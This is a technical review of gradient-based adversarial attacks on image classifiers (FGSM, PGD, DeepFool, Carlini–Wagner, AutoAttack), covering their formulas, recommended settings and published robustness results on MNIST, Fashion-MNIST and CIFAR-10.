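x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇L is the input gradient. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if the entry is exactly zero. Each pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack then clips the result to between 0 and 1. It needs one gradient evaluation per image.

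The sign comes from the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately. If the loss were linear in the pixels, changing a pixel with gradient entry g could raise the loss by at most ε|g|, and a full step of ε in the direction of g's sign would achieve this. The best step therefore changes even a pixel with a weak gradient by the full ε. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the pixels together, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others. The best single step is then proportional to the gradient, scaled to length ε.

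Leaving out the sign function makes the attack much weaker. The formula in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) omits it. A program that followed this formula literally would change the pixels by ε times the gradient, which is very small for an image that the model classifies confidently.

### FGSM on a linear classifier

Consider a classifier with two classes, in which the lead of the correct class (its logit minus the other logit) is a linear function of the pixels, w·x + b. Suppose the lead is 2 on some image and every weight in w is either +0.02 or −0.02. FGSM lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each pixel that has a negative one. Each of these changes takes 0.02ε off the lead, so together they take off ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The lead reaches zero when

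ε = 2 ÷ Σ|wᵢ|

An MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image has 784 inputs, so the absolute weights add up to 15.68 and the attack needs ε = 0.128. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the absolute weights add up to 61.44 and the attack needs only ε = 0.033, slightly more than 8/255.

Because the model is linear, no ℓ∞ attack of the same size can do better than FGSM. Random noise that moved each of the 784 pixels up or down by 0.128 would typically change the lead by only 0.128 × 0.02 × √784, or about 0.07, because most of the effects would cancel. FGSM changes the lead by 2 because it gives all 784 effects the same sign.

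Goodfellow and colleagues showed more generally that with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the attack changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε does not. When they attacked a logistic regression trained to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The comparison between 784 and 3,072 inputs assumes that the weights are the same size. If the larger classifier instead spread the same total of 15.68 over its 3,072 weights, each would be about 0.005 and the required ε would still be 0.128. If the two weight vectors had the same ℓ2 norm, the required ε would be 0.064. The example also ignores clipping. If clipping cancels about 40% of the moves on MNIST, as estimated earlier, the required ε would rise from 0.128 to about 0.21. The example therefore explains why extra inputs can make a model easier to attack, but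 it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 models are four times as fragile as MNIST models.

Real networks are also less linear than the example assumes. Many are linear only within small regions of the input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a straight line from an image crosses between regions. The image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the line towards the FGSM version crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. It also suggests how to improve on FGSM, because the gradient changes before the step ends.

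### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one large step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

The step size is α. After each step, Clip moves any pixel value that differs by more than ε from its value in the *original* image back to that limit, and keeps all values within the valid pixel range. Each step requires one gradient evaluation.

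Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, with ε counted in brightness levels. This gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose the rule by rough judgement, so that the attack could reach the edge of the allowed range without too much computation.

The clip must apply to the total change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the same method correctly in words, but its formula clips each step instead. Each step is already smaller than ε, so that clip would have no effect, and the total change could grow without limit.

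### PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is the basic iterative method from a random starting point. The attack first adds random noise within the budget to the image, then repeats the same step:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Π denotes projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, this is the same clipping as before. For ℓ2, projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, and each step follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of the gradient's sign. The attack is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

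Mądry and colleagues' settings are still the usual reference:

- MNIST: ε = 0.3, with 40 steps of 0.01
- CIFAR-10: ε = 8/255, with 7 steps of 2/255 in training and 7 or 20 in testing

Their heaviest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, or 2,000 gradient evaluations per image.

#### Steps and step size

The number of steps times the step size must exceed ε, or the attack cannot use its full budget. Ten steps of 0.01 on MNIST change a pixel by at most 0.1, so an attack that starts from the original image has an effective budget of at most 0.1, even if the paper states a larger ε. Mądry and colleagues' settings meet this condition, with 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 on MNIST and 7 × 2/255 = 14/255 on CIFAR-10.

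With a random start, 2ε is a safer minimum, because a pixel may start at one end of its allowed range and have to move to the other. On CIFAR-10 that distance is 16/255, so with 7 steps of 2/255 about an eighth of the pixels start too far from their target edge to reach it. Twenty steps cover 40/255, which is more than enough. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 cover 0.4, which is less than 2ε = 0.6, but this has little effect because most pixels are black and can only move between 0 and 0.3.

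Larger steps don't always make an attack stronger, because each step moves every pixel by the full α, and an attack with a large α jumps back and forth over a peak in the loss instead of settling on it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran a version of PGD with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous one) for 1,000 iterations, with step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did no better in the end. They concluded that the number of iterations is a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

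In a wider test on 43 defended models, most of them for CIFAR-10, momentum with a step of ε/4 was most often the best of the fixed-step versions. On CIFAR-10 this equals the 2/255 step that Mądry and colleagues used. The best step size still varied between models, so two or three are worth trying.

#### Random restarts

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss near its starting point, and a different start can lead to a different maximum. With restarts, the attack runs several times from new random points, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. If each run has a 10% chance of breaking an image, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs breaks it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Restarts also help when the gradient is useless at the original image but informative a short distance away.

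The gain from restarts is usually modest. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height, with no extreme outliers. Restarts therefore matter mostly for images whose peaks are close to the loss at which the label changes. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, going from 1 start to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

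#### A different loss

PGD can maximize any function that increases as the model gets closer to an error. The main alternative to cross-entropy is the margin loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Tables often label PGD with this loss "CW", as Mądry and colleagues' do. The "CW-20" in *CARD* (2026), a paper on training small robust networks from larger ones, is also a 20-step attack based on the margin loss. It is a fixed-budget attack that uses 20 gradient evaluations, while the original Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the perturbation and uses thousands, so the two should not share a row in a comparison.

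### DeepFool

DeepFool asks how far away the nearest class boundary is. For the linear classifier above, the answer is a textbook formula: the shortest ℓ2 path to the boundary has length (lead) ÷ ‖w‖₂ and runs straight along the weights. With 784 weights of ±0.02, ‖w‖₂ is 0.56, so the distance is 3.6. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula to networks by pretending at each step that the network is linear:

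1. For each wrong class k, compute how far its logit is behind the correct one (the gap) and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide each gap by the ℓ2 norm of its gradient. The result estimates the distance to the boundary with class k.
3. Move to the closest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The attack tends to stop exactly on a boundary, so the published version multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. This overshoot is the attack's main setting. For the ℓ∞ version, the program instead divides by the sum of the absolute gradient entries and moves along the sign of the gradient. On the linear example, this version finds ε = 0.128 in one step, the same value as FGSM.

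Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three iterations. Each iteration computes the gradient of each of the ten logits, so an image takes around 20 gradient evaluations. On a 2015 laptop, with a small network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per MNIST image, FGSM took 20 milliseconds, and the older method of Szegedy and colleagues took over 4 seconds.

At each step, DeepFool moves toward the decision boundary it estimates to be closest, and it never revisits earlier steps, so its perturbation is not guaranteed to be the smallest. The published algorithm also has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If a program clips only at the end, some images may return to their correct label, so labels need to be checked after clipping.

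### Carlini–Wagner

The Carlini–Wagner attack also looks for the smallest perturbation, but it searches for much longer. In its untargeted ℓ2 form, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(Z_y − max Z_other, −κ)

where δ is the perturbation, Z_y is the logit of the correct class at x′, and max Z_other is the highest of the wrong logits. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive as long as the model is right, and with κ = 0 it drops to zero once the model is wrong. The constant c sets how much the error matters relative to the size of the change.

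The linear example shows why c needs tuning. The perturbation that minimises the sum grows in proportion to c until it reaches the boundary. With 784 weights of ±0.02 and a lead of 2, this happens at c = 12.8, and the attack fails with any smaller c. With 3,072 such weights, c only has to reach 3.3. In a real network the right value differs from image to image, so the attack finds it by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. A c that is far too large always produces an error, but the first steps then move quickly towards the error and the final perturbation is bigger than necessary.

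Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices for f. Cross-entropy was the worst, producing perturbations about three times as large as those from the best choice. Its gradient is around a millionth near a confidently classified image and around a half near the adversarial example, so no single c works for the whole path between them. Logits change much more evenly along that path.

The attack writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. This expression lies between 0 and 1 for every w, so pixel values stay valid without clipping. The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its own step sizes.

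Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 Adam iterations each, a total of 200,000 gradient evaluations per image. This was generous, since 1,000 iterations came within 5% of the best result in 92% of cases. Later users cut the cost much further. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) gives settings for all three sets:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
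|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value of c | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Binary-search steps | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Iterations per step, at most | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Adam learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Gradient evaluations, at most | 1,400 | 1,800 | 900 |

These runs take less than a hundredth of the computation of the original, and their perturbations may be larger as a result. Before reporting sizes from such a short run, it is worth running the attack on a few hundred images with 1,000 iterations per step to see whether the sizes shrink. "Carlini–Wagner with default settings" can also mean different algorithms in different libraries. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), that library's version replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search.

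The setting κ controls how confident the model must be in the wrong label. With κ = 0, the adversarial example sits at the decision boundary, and as Wiyatno and colleagues note, any slight change may undo it. A higher κ gives a larger perturbation that is harder to undo, which is mainly useful for transfer attacks. At κ = 0, even saving the image can undo the attack, because rounding 3,072 values to whole brightness levels adds a random change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.06, and the average perturbation Carlini and Wagner found on CIFAR-10 was only 0.17 for the easiest wrong label. They therefore rounded every image before counting it as a success, and adjusted single pixels if rounding had spoiled the result.

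The ℓ∞ version needs a different penalty because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so penalising it does nothing to reduce the others. Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold τ, lowered τ by 10% whenever all changes were below it, and stopped when some change remained above it.

### AutoAttack

Each attack so far has to be tuned by hand, and a bad choice of settings makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid this tuning. The user specifies only the norm and ε, and AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

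**APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The first step is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. With the standard 100 iterations, the attack checks whether to halve the step after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far, so the search is wide at first and then refines the best point. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

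**APGD-T** uses the same search with a different loss, because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when a model's logits are large, even if nobody intended this as a defence. Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 6 and 2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, but the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work again.

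Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(Z_y − max Z_other) ÷ (Z_1st − Z_3rd)

This is −4/8 = −0.5 for logits of 10, 6 and 2, and −400/800 = −0.5 for logits of 1,000, 600 and 200. APGD-T uses a targeted form of the loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class in these three datasets. Its denominator uses the average of the third and fourth largest logits because, with the third alone, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the target class ranked third, and the loss would be stuck at −1.

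**FAB-T** (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Like DeepFool, it approximates the decision boundary as locally linear, and it repeats the search for each of nine target classes. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the perturbation is within ε. FAB-T often works on models with gradient masking, where PGD fails.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, checks the model's new scores, and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. It repeats this up to 5,000 times with shrinking squares. It is meant for models whose gradients are useless to an attacker. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests made the network's output jump in tiny steps, so the gradient did not help predict the next jump. FAB-T failed on every image against this model, while Square Attack cut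 its accuracy from 79% to 20%.

For an image that survives everything, the full run takes 100 iterations of APGD-CE, 900 of APGD-T, 900 of FAB-T and 5,000 forward passes for Square Attack. Images that one part has already broken don't need the others, so weak models are much cheaper to test. (The introduction to Croce and Hein's paper mentions five restarts for each gradient attack, but the configuration they describe later has a single APGD-CE run and nine targets for the other two.)

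Randomized models, such as those that add noise to the input, need a special version of the evaluation. This version averages 20 gradients at each point in APGD and omits FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that the noise can push them back across it.

| Attack | Type | What it optimises | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | fixed budget | cross-entropy, one step | 1 |
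| Basic iterative method | fixed budget | cross-entropy | 10 at 8/255 |
| PGD | fixed budget | cross-entropy or margin | 7 to 2,000 |
| DeepFool | smallest perturbation | distance to the nearest boundary | about 20 |
| Carlini–Wagner | smallest perturbation | ℓ2 size plus weighted margin | 900 to 200,000 |
| AutoAttack | mostly fixed budget | four different objectives | at least 1,900, plus 5,000 forward passes |

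### One curve for both types of attack

PGD produces a robust accuracy at one ε, while DeepFool produces a list of perturbation sizes. Plotting both results on a curve of robust accuracy against ε makes them comparable.

For a smallest-perturbation attack, one run gives the whole curve. Suppose DeepFool's ℓ∞ version runs on ten CIFAR-10 images. The model already misclassifies one of them, which counts as a perturbation of 0. The sizes for the other nine are 0.008, 0.012, 0.015, 0.020, 0.024, 0.028, 0.035, 0.050 and 0.090. The robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose size is greater than ε:

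| ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Each run of a fixed-budget attack gives one point on the curve of accuracy against ε, so the attack has to be run again at each ε. If the model's accuracy at ε = 8/255 is 20% under PGD and 30% under DeepFool, PGD is the stronger attack at that budget. At any given ε, the attack with the lower curve is stronger, but two curves can cross, so which attack is stronger can depend on ε.

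An evaluation can search for the smallest ε at which PGD succeeds on each image, instead of running it at preset values of ε. Carlini and Wagner did this to compare FGSM and the basic iterative method with their own attack. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient attacks, uses 10 search steps and limits each attack to 2,000 queries in total. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which builds on it, counts each forward and each backward pass as one query, which leaves about 100 PGD steps for each ε tried. Giving attacks equal numbers of queries is fairer than giving them equal numbers of iterations, since an iteration of DeepFool takes ten times as much computation as one of PGD.

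The area under the full curve equals the average smallest perturbation, which is 0.028 in the example. *Adversarial Frontiers* uses such an area as its overall score. This measure is convenient, but a single image that needs a large perturbation can dominate it. The image at 0.090 contributes almost a third of the total. The median, where the curve crosses 50%, is less sensitive to such images.

Without a common curve, it is easy to compare attacks using different statistics. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported DeepFool's average perturbation on each network, but for FGSM they reported the single ε that fooled 90% of the images. On a small MNIST network, the ℓ∞ figures were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM. Part of that gap would remain even if the two attacks were equally good, because an ε that works for 90% of images is normally larger than the average image needs.

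Both attacks must use the same norm for the curve to be valid. The true accuracy curve never rises as ε grows, because any perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. The curve measured with FGSM can rise, because FGSM always moves the full ε and may jump past a narrow region of errors. An image misclassified under FGSM at one ε should therefore count as misclassified at every larger ε.

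### What to run on each dataset

Papers from 2025 and 2026 largely agree on how to attack CIFAR-10 models. *CARD* tests its models with FGSM, PGD-20 (20 steps), CW-20 and standard AutoAttack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the most reliable evaluation to date. *MemLoss* (2025) also uses AutoAttack, along with a PGD attack with 40 steps of 0.01, 5 restarts and a budget of 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, defaults to 100 PGD steps of about 2/255 at the same budget.

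AutoAttack became the standard partly because it meets most of a widely cited 2019 checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the checklist as requiring attacks that are diverse, converged and adapted to the defence. AutoAttack meets the first two requirements but cannot meet the third, because its settings are fixed. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, call it a minimum test for new defences.

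Full AutoAttack takes a lot of compute, so some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 steps instead of 100, a quarter of the test images, and three of the four attacks, omitting FAB. The paper justifies the shorter run by arguing that vulnerable images usually break early and extra steps rarely break the rest. *MemLoss* offers some support, since its model had 52.10% robust accuracy after both 500 and 1,000 PGD steps. But both runs are far longer than 40 steps, and Croce and Hein found that their automatic PGD reached a higher loss with more iterations. A shortened run is fine for comparing models within one paper, but its figures aren't comparable with standard AutoAttack results. With 2,500 images, they are also uncertain by about two percentage points.

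For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' settings are still a sensible choice, with 100 steps and 20 restarts for a final result. AutoAttack needs no changes apart from ε. Dropping Square Attack to save time would be a mistake, because it was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

Fashion-MNIST has no settled convention, so the rules above have to be used to choose its settings. At ε = 0.1, 40 steps of 0.01 allow a total movement of 0.4, which is twice the safer minimum of 2ε. AutoAttack again needs only the budget ε.

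| ℓ∞ settings | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8/255 |
| PGD, quick check | 40 steps of 0.01 | 40 steps of 0.01 | 20 steps of 2/255 |
| PGD, thorough | 100 steps of 0.01, 20 restarts | 100 steps of 0.01, 20 restarts | 40 steps of 0.01, 5 restarts |
| Final result for a defended model | AutoAttack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack |

These settings are for defended models. Undefended ones, as explained earlier, call for a lower ε or a smallest-perturbation attack.

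On any dataset, a simple way to check PGD's settings is to double the number of steps and then the number of restarts. If robust accuracy falls noticeably, the original settings were too weak. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* warns that robustness evaluations are particularly sensitive to attack configuration and implementation details, so a published result should state the norm, ε, loss, number of steps, step size, type of start, number of restarts, number of images, and the library and its version.

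## How strong each attack is when it can use the model's gradients

At the usual perturbation budgets, PGD makes undefended models misclassify nearly every image on all three datasets, while FGSM usually leaves some images correctly classified. Adversarially trained models are far more resistant, but PGD still lowers their accuracy more than FGSM does, by an amount that varies a lot between datasets. Most of the supporting measurements date from 2016 to 2020. Unless otherwise noted, the budgets in this section are ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

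### Undefended models

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. FGSM cut its accuracy to 6.4%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

In *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, Addepalli et al. (2020) ran the same white-box attacks on all three datasets. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a LeNet variant with four convolutional layers for the two grayscale datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The step size was 0.01 for the grayscale datasets and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The longest PGD attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and the basic iterative method ran for 40 steps on the grayscale datasets and 7 on CIFAR-10.

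| Robust accuracy, undefended networks | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.2% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| FGSM | 82.7% | 16.6% | 16.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The 82.7% accuracy under FGSM on MNIST is probably an error. Mądry's network was just as accurate before the attack, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% at the same budget. Addepalli and colleagues also tested their MNIST network on FGSM images made with an undefended network of the same design, and its accuracy was 16.6%. The same transfer test gave 16.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 16.0% on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the white-box figures, so the images may well have been made with the attacked network itself. If so, the white-box figure for MNIST should also be about 16.6%.

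The remaining FGSM figures are plausible, but FGSM can rank two models in the wrong order. Addepalli and colleagues tested Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. On Fashion-MNIST, the Mixup network kept 37.7% accuracy under FGSM, more than twice that of the ordinary network, but its accuracy fell to zero under PGD. It was also easier to fool than the ordinary network, since the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 change of only 0.19, compared with 0.41.

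On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues attacked two undefended ResNets, one with layers ten times as wide as the other.

| Robust accuracy, undefended, CIFAR-10 | Narrow ResNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| FGSM after a small random step | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.8% | 3.5% |

The random step makes FGSM stronger here, even though the attack still computes only one gradient. This suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the rest of the allowed range, and that a gradient computed a short distance away is often better.

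The wide network did slightly better under every attack, but extra width may only make the gradients less useful to the attacker. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) varied the number of filters in undefended networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. Networks with more filters were more resistant to FGSM and PGD, but not to Carlini–Wagner. The input gradients also shrank as the networks grew, which hinders attacks on the cross-entropy loss. Carlini–Wagner works on the logits instead.

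To study the effect of the amount of training data, Sun and colleagues trained undefended networks on growing portions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then added artificial images from a generator trained on the same data. They attacked the networks with FGSM, FGSM with a random step, PGD and the ℓ2 version of Carlini–Wagner. They scored only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so their measure equals 100% minus the attack success rate.

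On all three datasets, adding training data at first made the networks easier to fool, then harder. The amount of data needed to reach this turning point was smallest on MNIST, larger on Fashion-MNIST, and largest on CIFAR-10. It was also larger under Carlini–Wagner than under the other attacks. With the largest training sets, nearly every attack failed.

Sun and colleagues' own measurements give some reason to doubt their view that this is real robustness. As the training sets grew, the networks' confidence approached its maximum and the input gradients almost vanished, which is enough to stop FGSM and PGD even if adversarial examples still exist. This would also explain why Carlini–Wagner kept succeeding for longer. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, would have been a useful check.

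### Adversarially trained models

#### MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained the same small MNIST network against PGD. Its accuracy was 98.8% without an attack, and the table shows how much further that accuracy fell as they gave the attack more computation.

| Attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network | Gradient evaluations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
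| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Every increase in effort still produced new errors, so the true minimum accuracy is probably below 89.3%. PGD on the margin loss, with 40 steps, left accuracy at 94.0%, so it was slightly weaker on this network than 40-step PGD on cross-entropy.

Mądry and colleagues examined the network to see how it resisted such large changes. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were in use, and each had a single nonzero weight. The first layer therefore makes three copies of the image and sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. If a pixel's value is more than ε below the threshold, no allowed change to it affects the rest of the network.

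These thresholds probably also explain why extra restarts help so much. A pixel below the threshold has a gradient of exactly zero, so PGD gets no information about the effect of raising it further. A random start moves some pixels above the threshold, where they do have a gradient, and each start moves different ones.

However, thresholds alone do not protect a network. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled these networks on every test image.

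#### Fashion-MNIST

Addepalli and colleagues trained a Fashion-MNIST network with PGD as one of the comparisons for their own defence. It had 87.4% accuracy before any attack, about five points less than the undefended network. Its accuracy was 81.4% under FGSM, 80.2% under the basic iterative method and 79.0% under PGD with 1,000 steps. PGD with 40 steps had already lowered accuracy to 79.1%, so the longer run added almost nothing here.

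Restarts also add little. On a sample of 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, increasing the number of starts from 1 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy from 80.6% to 79.6%. On MNIST, the same increase lowered it from 92.9% to 90.6%.

PGD overturned 1 − 79.0/87.4 = 9.6% of the initially correct answers on Fashion-MNIST, and the strongest attack on Mądry's MNIST network overturned the same share, 1 − 89.3/98.8 = 9.6%. The robust accuracies are about ten points apart entirely because the Fashion-MNIST network misclassified more images before the attack. The perturbation budgets differ by a factor of three, so the equal rates do not mean that the two networks are equally robust.

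#### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is much harder to defend. Mądry's wide ResNet had 87.3% accuracy after adversarial training. FGSM lowered this to 56.1%, 7-step PGD to 50.0%, and 20-step PGD to 45.8%. The 20-step attack's success rate was therefore 48%, five times the rate on MNIST, with a budget a tenth the size.

The narrow ResNet had 79.4% accuracy without an attack and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. Making the network ten times wider raised accuracy by eight points without an attack but by only two points under PGD.

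Addepalli and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 gave similar results, with 54.6% accuracy under FGSM and 47.4% under 20-step PGD. Increasing PGD to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only to 47.0%. On CIFAR-10, unlike on MNIST, 20 steps from one random start therefore come close to the best PGD can do.

#### Targeted attacks and random noise

Addepalli and colleagues' own defence trains the network, without adversarial examples, to give nearly the same logits for an image and for a copy with far fewer brightness levels. Under 1,000-step PGD, their networks kept 85.7% accuracy on MNIST, 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 34.4% on CIFAR-10. These figures are below those for adversarial training but far above zero.

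They also attacked these networks with a targeted version of PGD, which tried to produce the label that the network considered least likely.

| Robust accuracy under 1,000-step PGD | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 85.7% | 67.7% | 34.4% |
| A random wrong label | 94.8% | 83.5% | 63.1% |
| The least likely label | 95.6% | 85.5% | 65.2% |

On CIFAR-10, switching between a targeted and an untargeted attack changes the result by about 30 points. That is more than the difference between FGSM and PGD on any adversarially trained network above, so a comparison that mixes targeted and untargeted attacks is not informative.

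Comparing an attack with random noise shows how much the gradient contributes. Addepalli and colleagues added noise within the 8/255 budget to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100,000 random draws per image. Accuracy on the noisy images was 79.8%, compared with 82.4% on the full test set without noise. PGD lowered the same network's accuracy to about 35%, so nearly all of its effect comes from the direction of the change rather than its size.

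### The gap between FGSM and PGD

PGD cannot improve on FGSM when the loss is linear, so a large gap between the two attacks means that the loss is strongly curved within the perturbation budget.

On the undefended narrow ResNet for CIFAR-10, PGD broke 97% of the images that survived FGSM, reducing the surviving share from 27.5% to 0.8%. On the adversarially trained version, it broke only 15% of the survivors, reducing their share from 51.7% to 43.7%. Adversarial training had evidently made the loss much closer to linear within the budget, so a single gradient at the original image was already a fairly good guide.

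The results for FGSM with a random step support this explanation. The random step made FGSM stronger on the undefended networks but weaker on the adversarially trained wide ResNet, where it left 60.3% accuracy instead of 56.1%. When the first gradient is reliable, a random step uses up part of the perturbation budget without helping the attack.

(This applies to networks trained against PGD. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples alone looked excellent under FGSM and fell to zero under PGD.)

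On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the error rate rose from 4.4% under FGSM to 10.7% under the strongest PGD attack. Both rates include the 1.2% of test images that the network misclassified without an attack. FGSM therefore missed most of the adversarial examples on this network, probably because of the flat regions below the thresholds. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rate rose only from 18.6% to 21.0%, which suggests a much smoother loss surface at that budget.

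Mądry and colleagues also examined the loss surfaces by running PGD 20 times from random starts around the same image and plotting the loss after every step. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss climbed quickly and then levelled off. The final losses were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on undefended ones, so a longer search has less to gain on the trained networks.

Any two peaks in the loss were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed range, and their perturbations were almost at right angles to each other. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

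They then measured the loss along straight lines from several CIFAR-10 images to their adversarial versions. Close to the original image, the loss sometimes rose faster towards the FGSM version. At the edge of the allowed range, the PGD version always had the higher loss.

### The smallest perturbations that work

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner ran their attack and several older ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their undefended networks were 99.5% accurate on MNIST and 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. They targeted every wrong label for each image and reported the average distance from the original image for the easiest label, a measure close to that of an untargeted attack. For FGSM and the basic iterative method, they searched for the smallest ε that worked.

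| Average distance, easiest wrong label | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 2.11 | 0.85 |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.0092 |
| Basic iterative method | ℓ∞ | 0.14 | 0.0078 |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.015 |

In ℓ∞, the much simpler basic iterative method is about as good as Carlini–Wagner, and slightly better on CIFAR-10. Its average distance there is 0.0078, or about 2/255, which is two brightness steps. The usual budget of 8/255 is four times as large, which explains why iterated attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 networks hardly ever fail.

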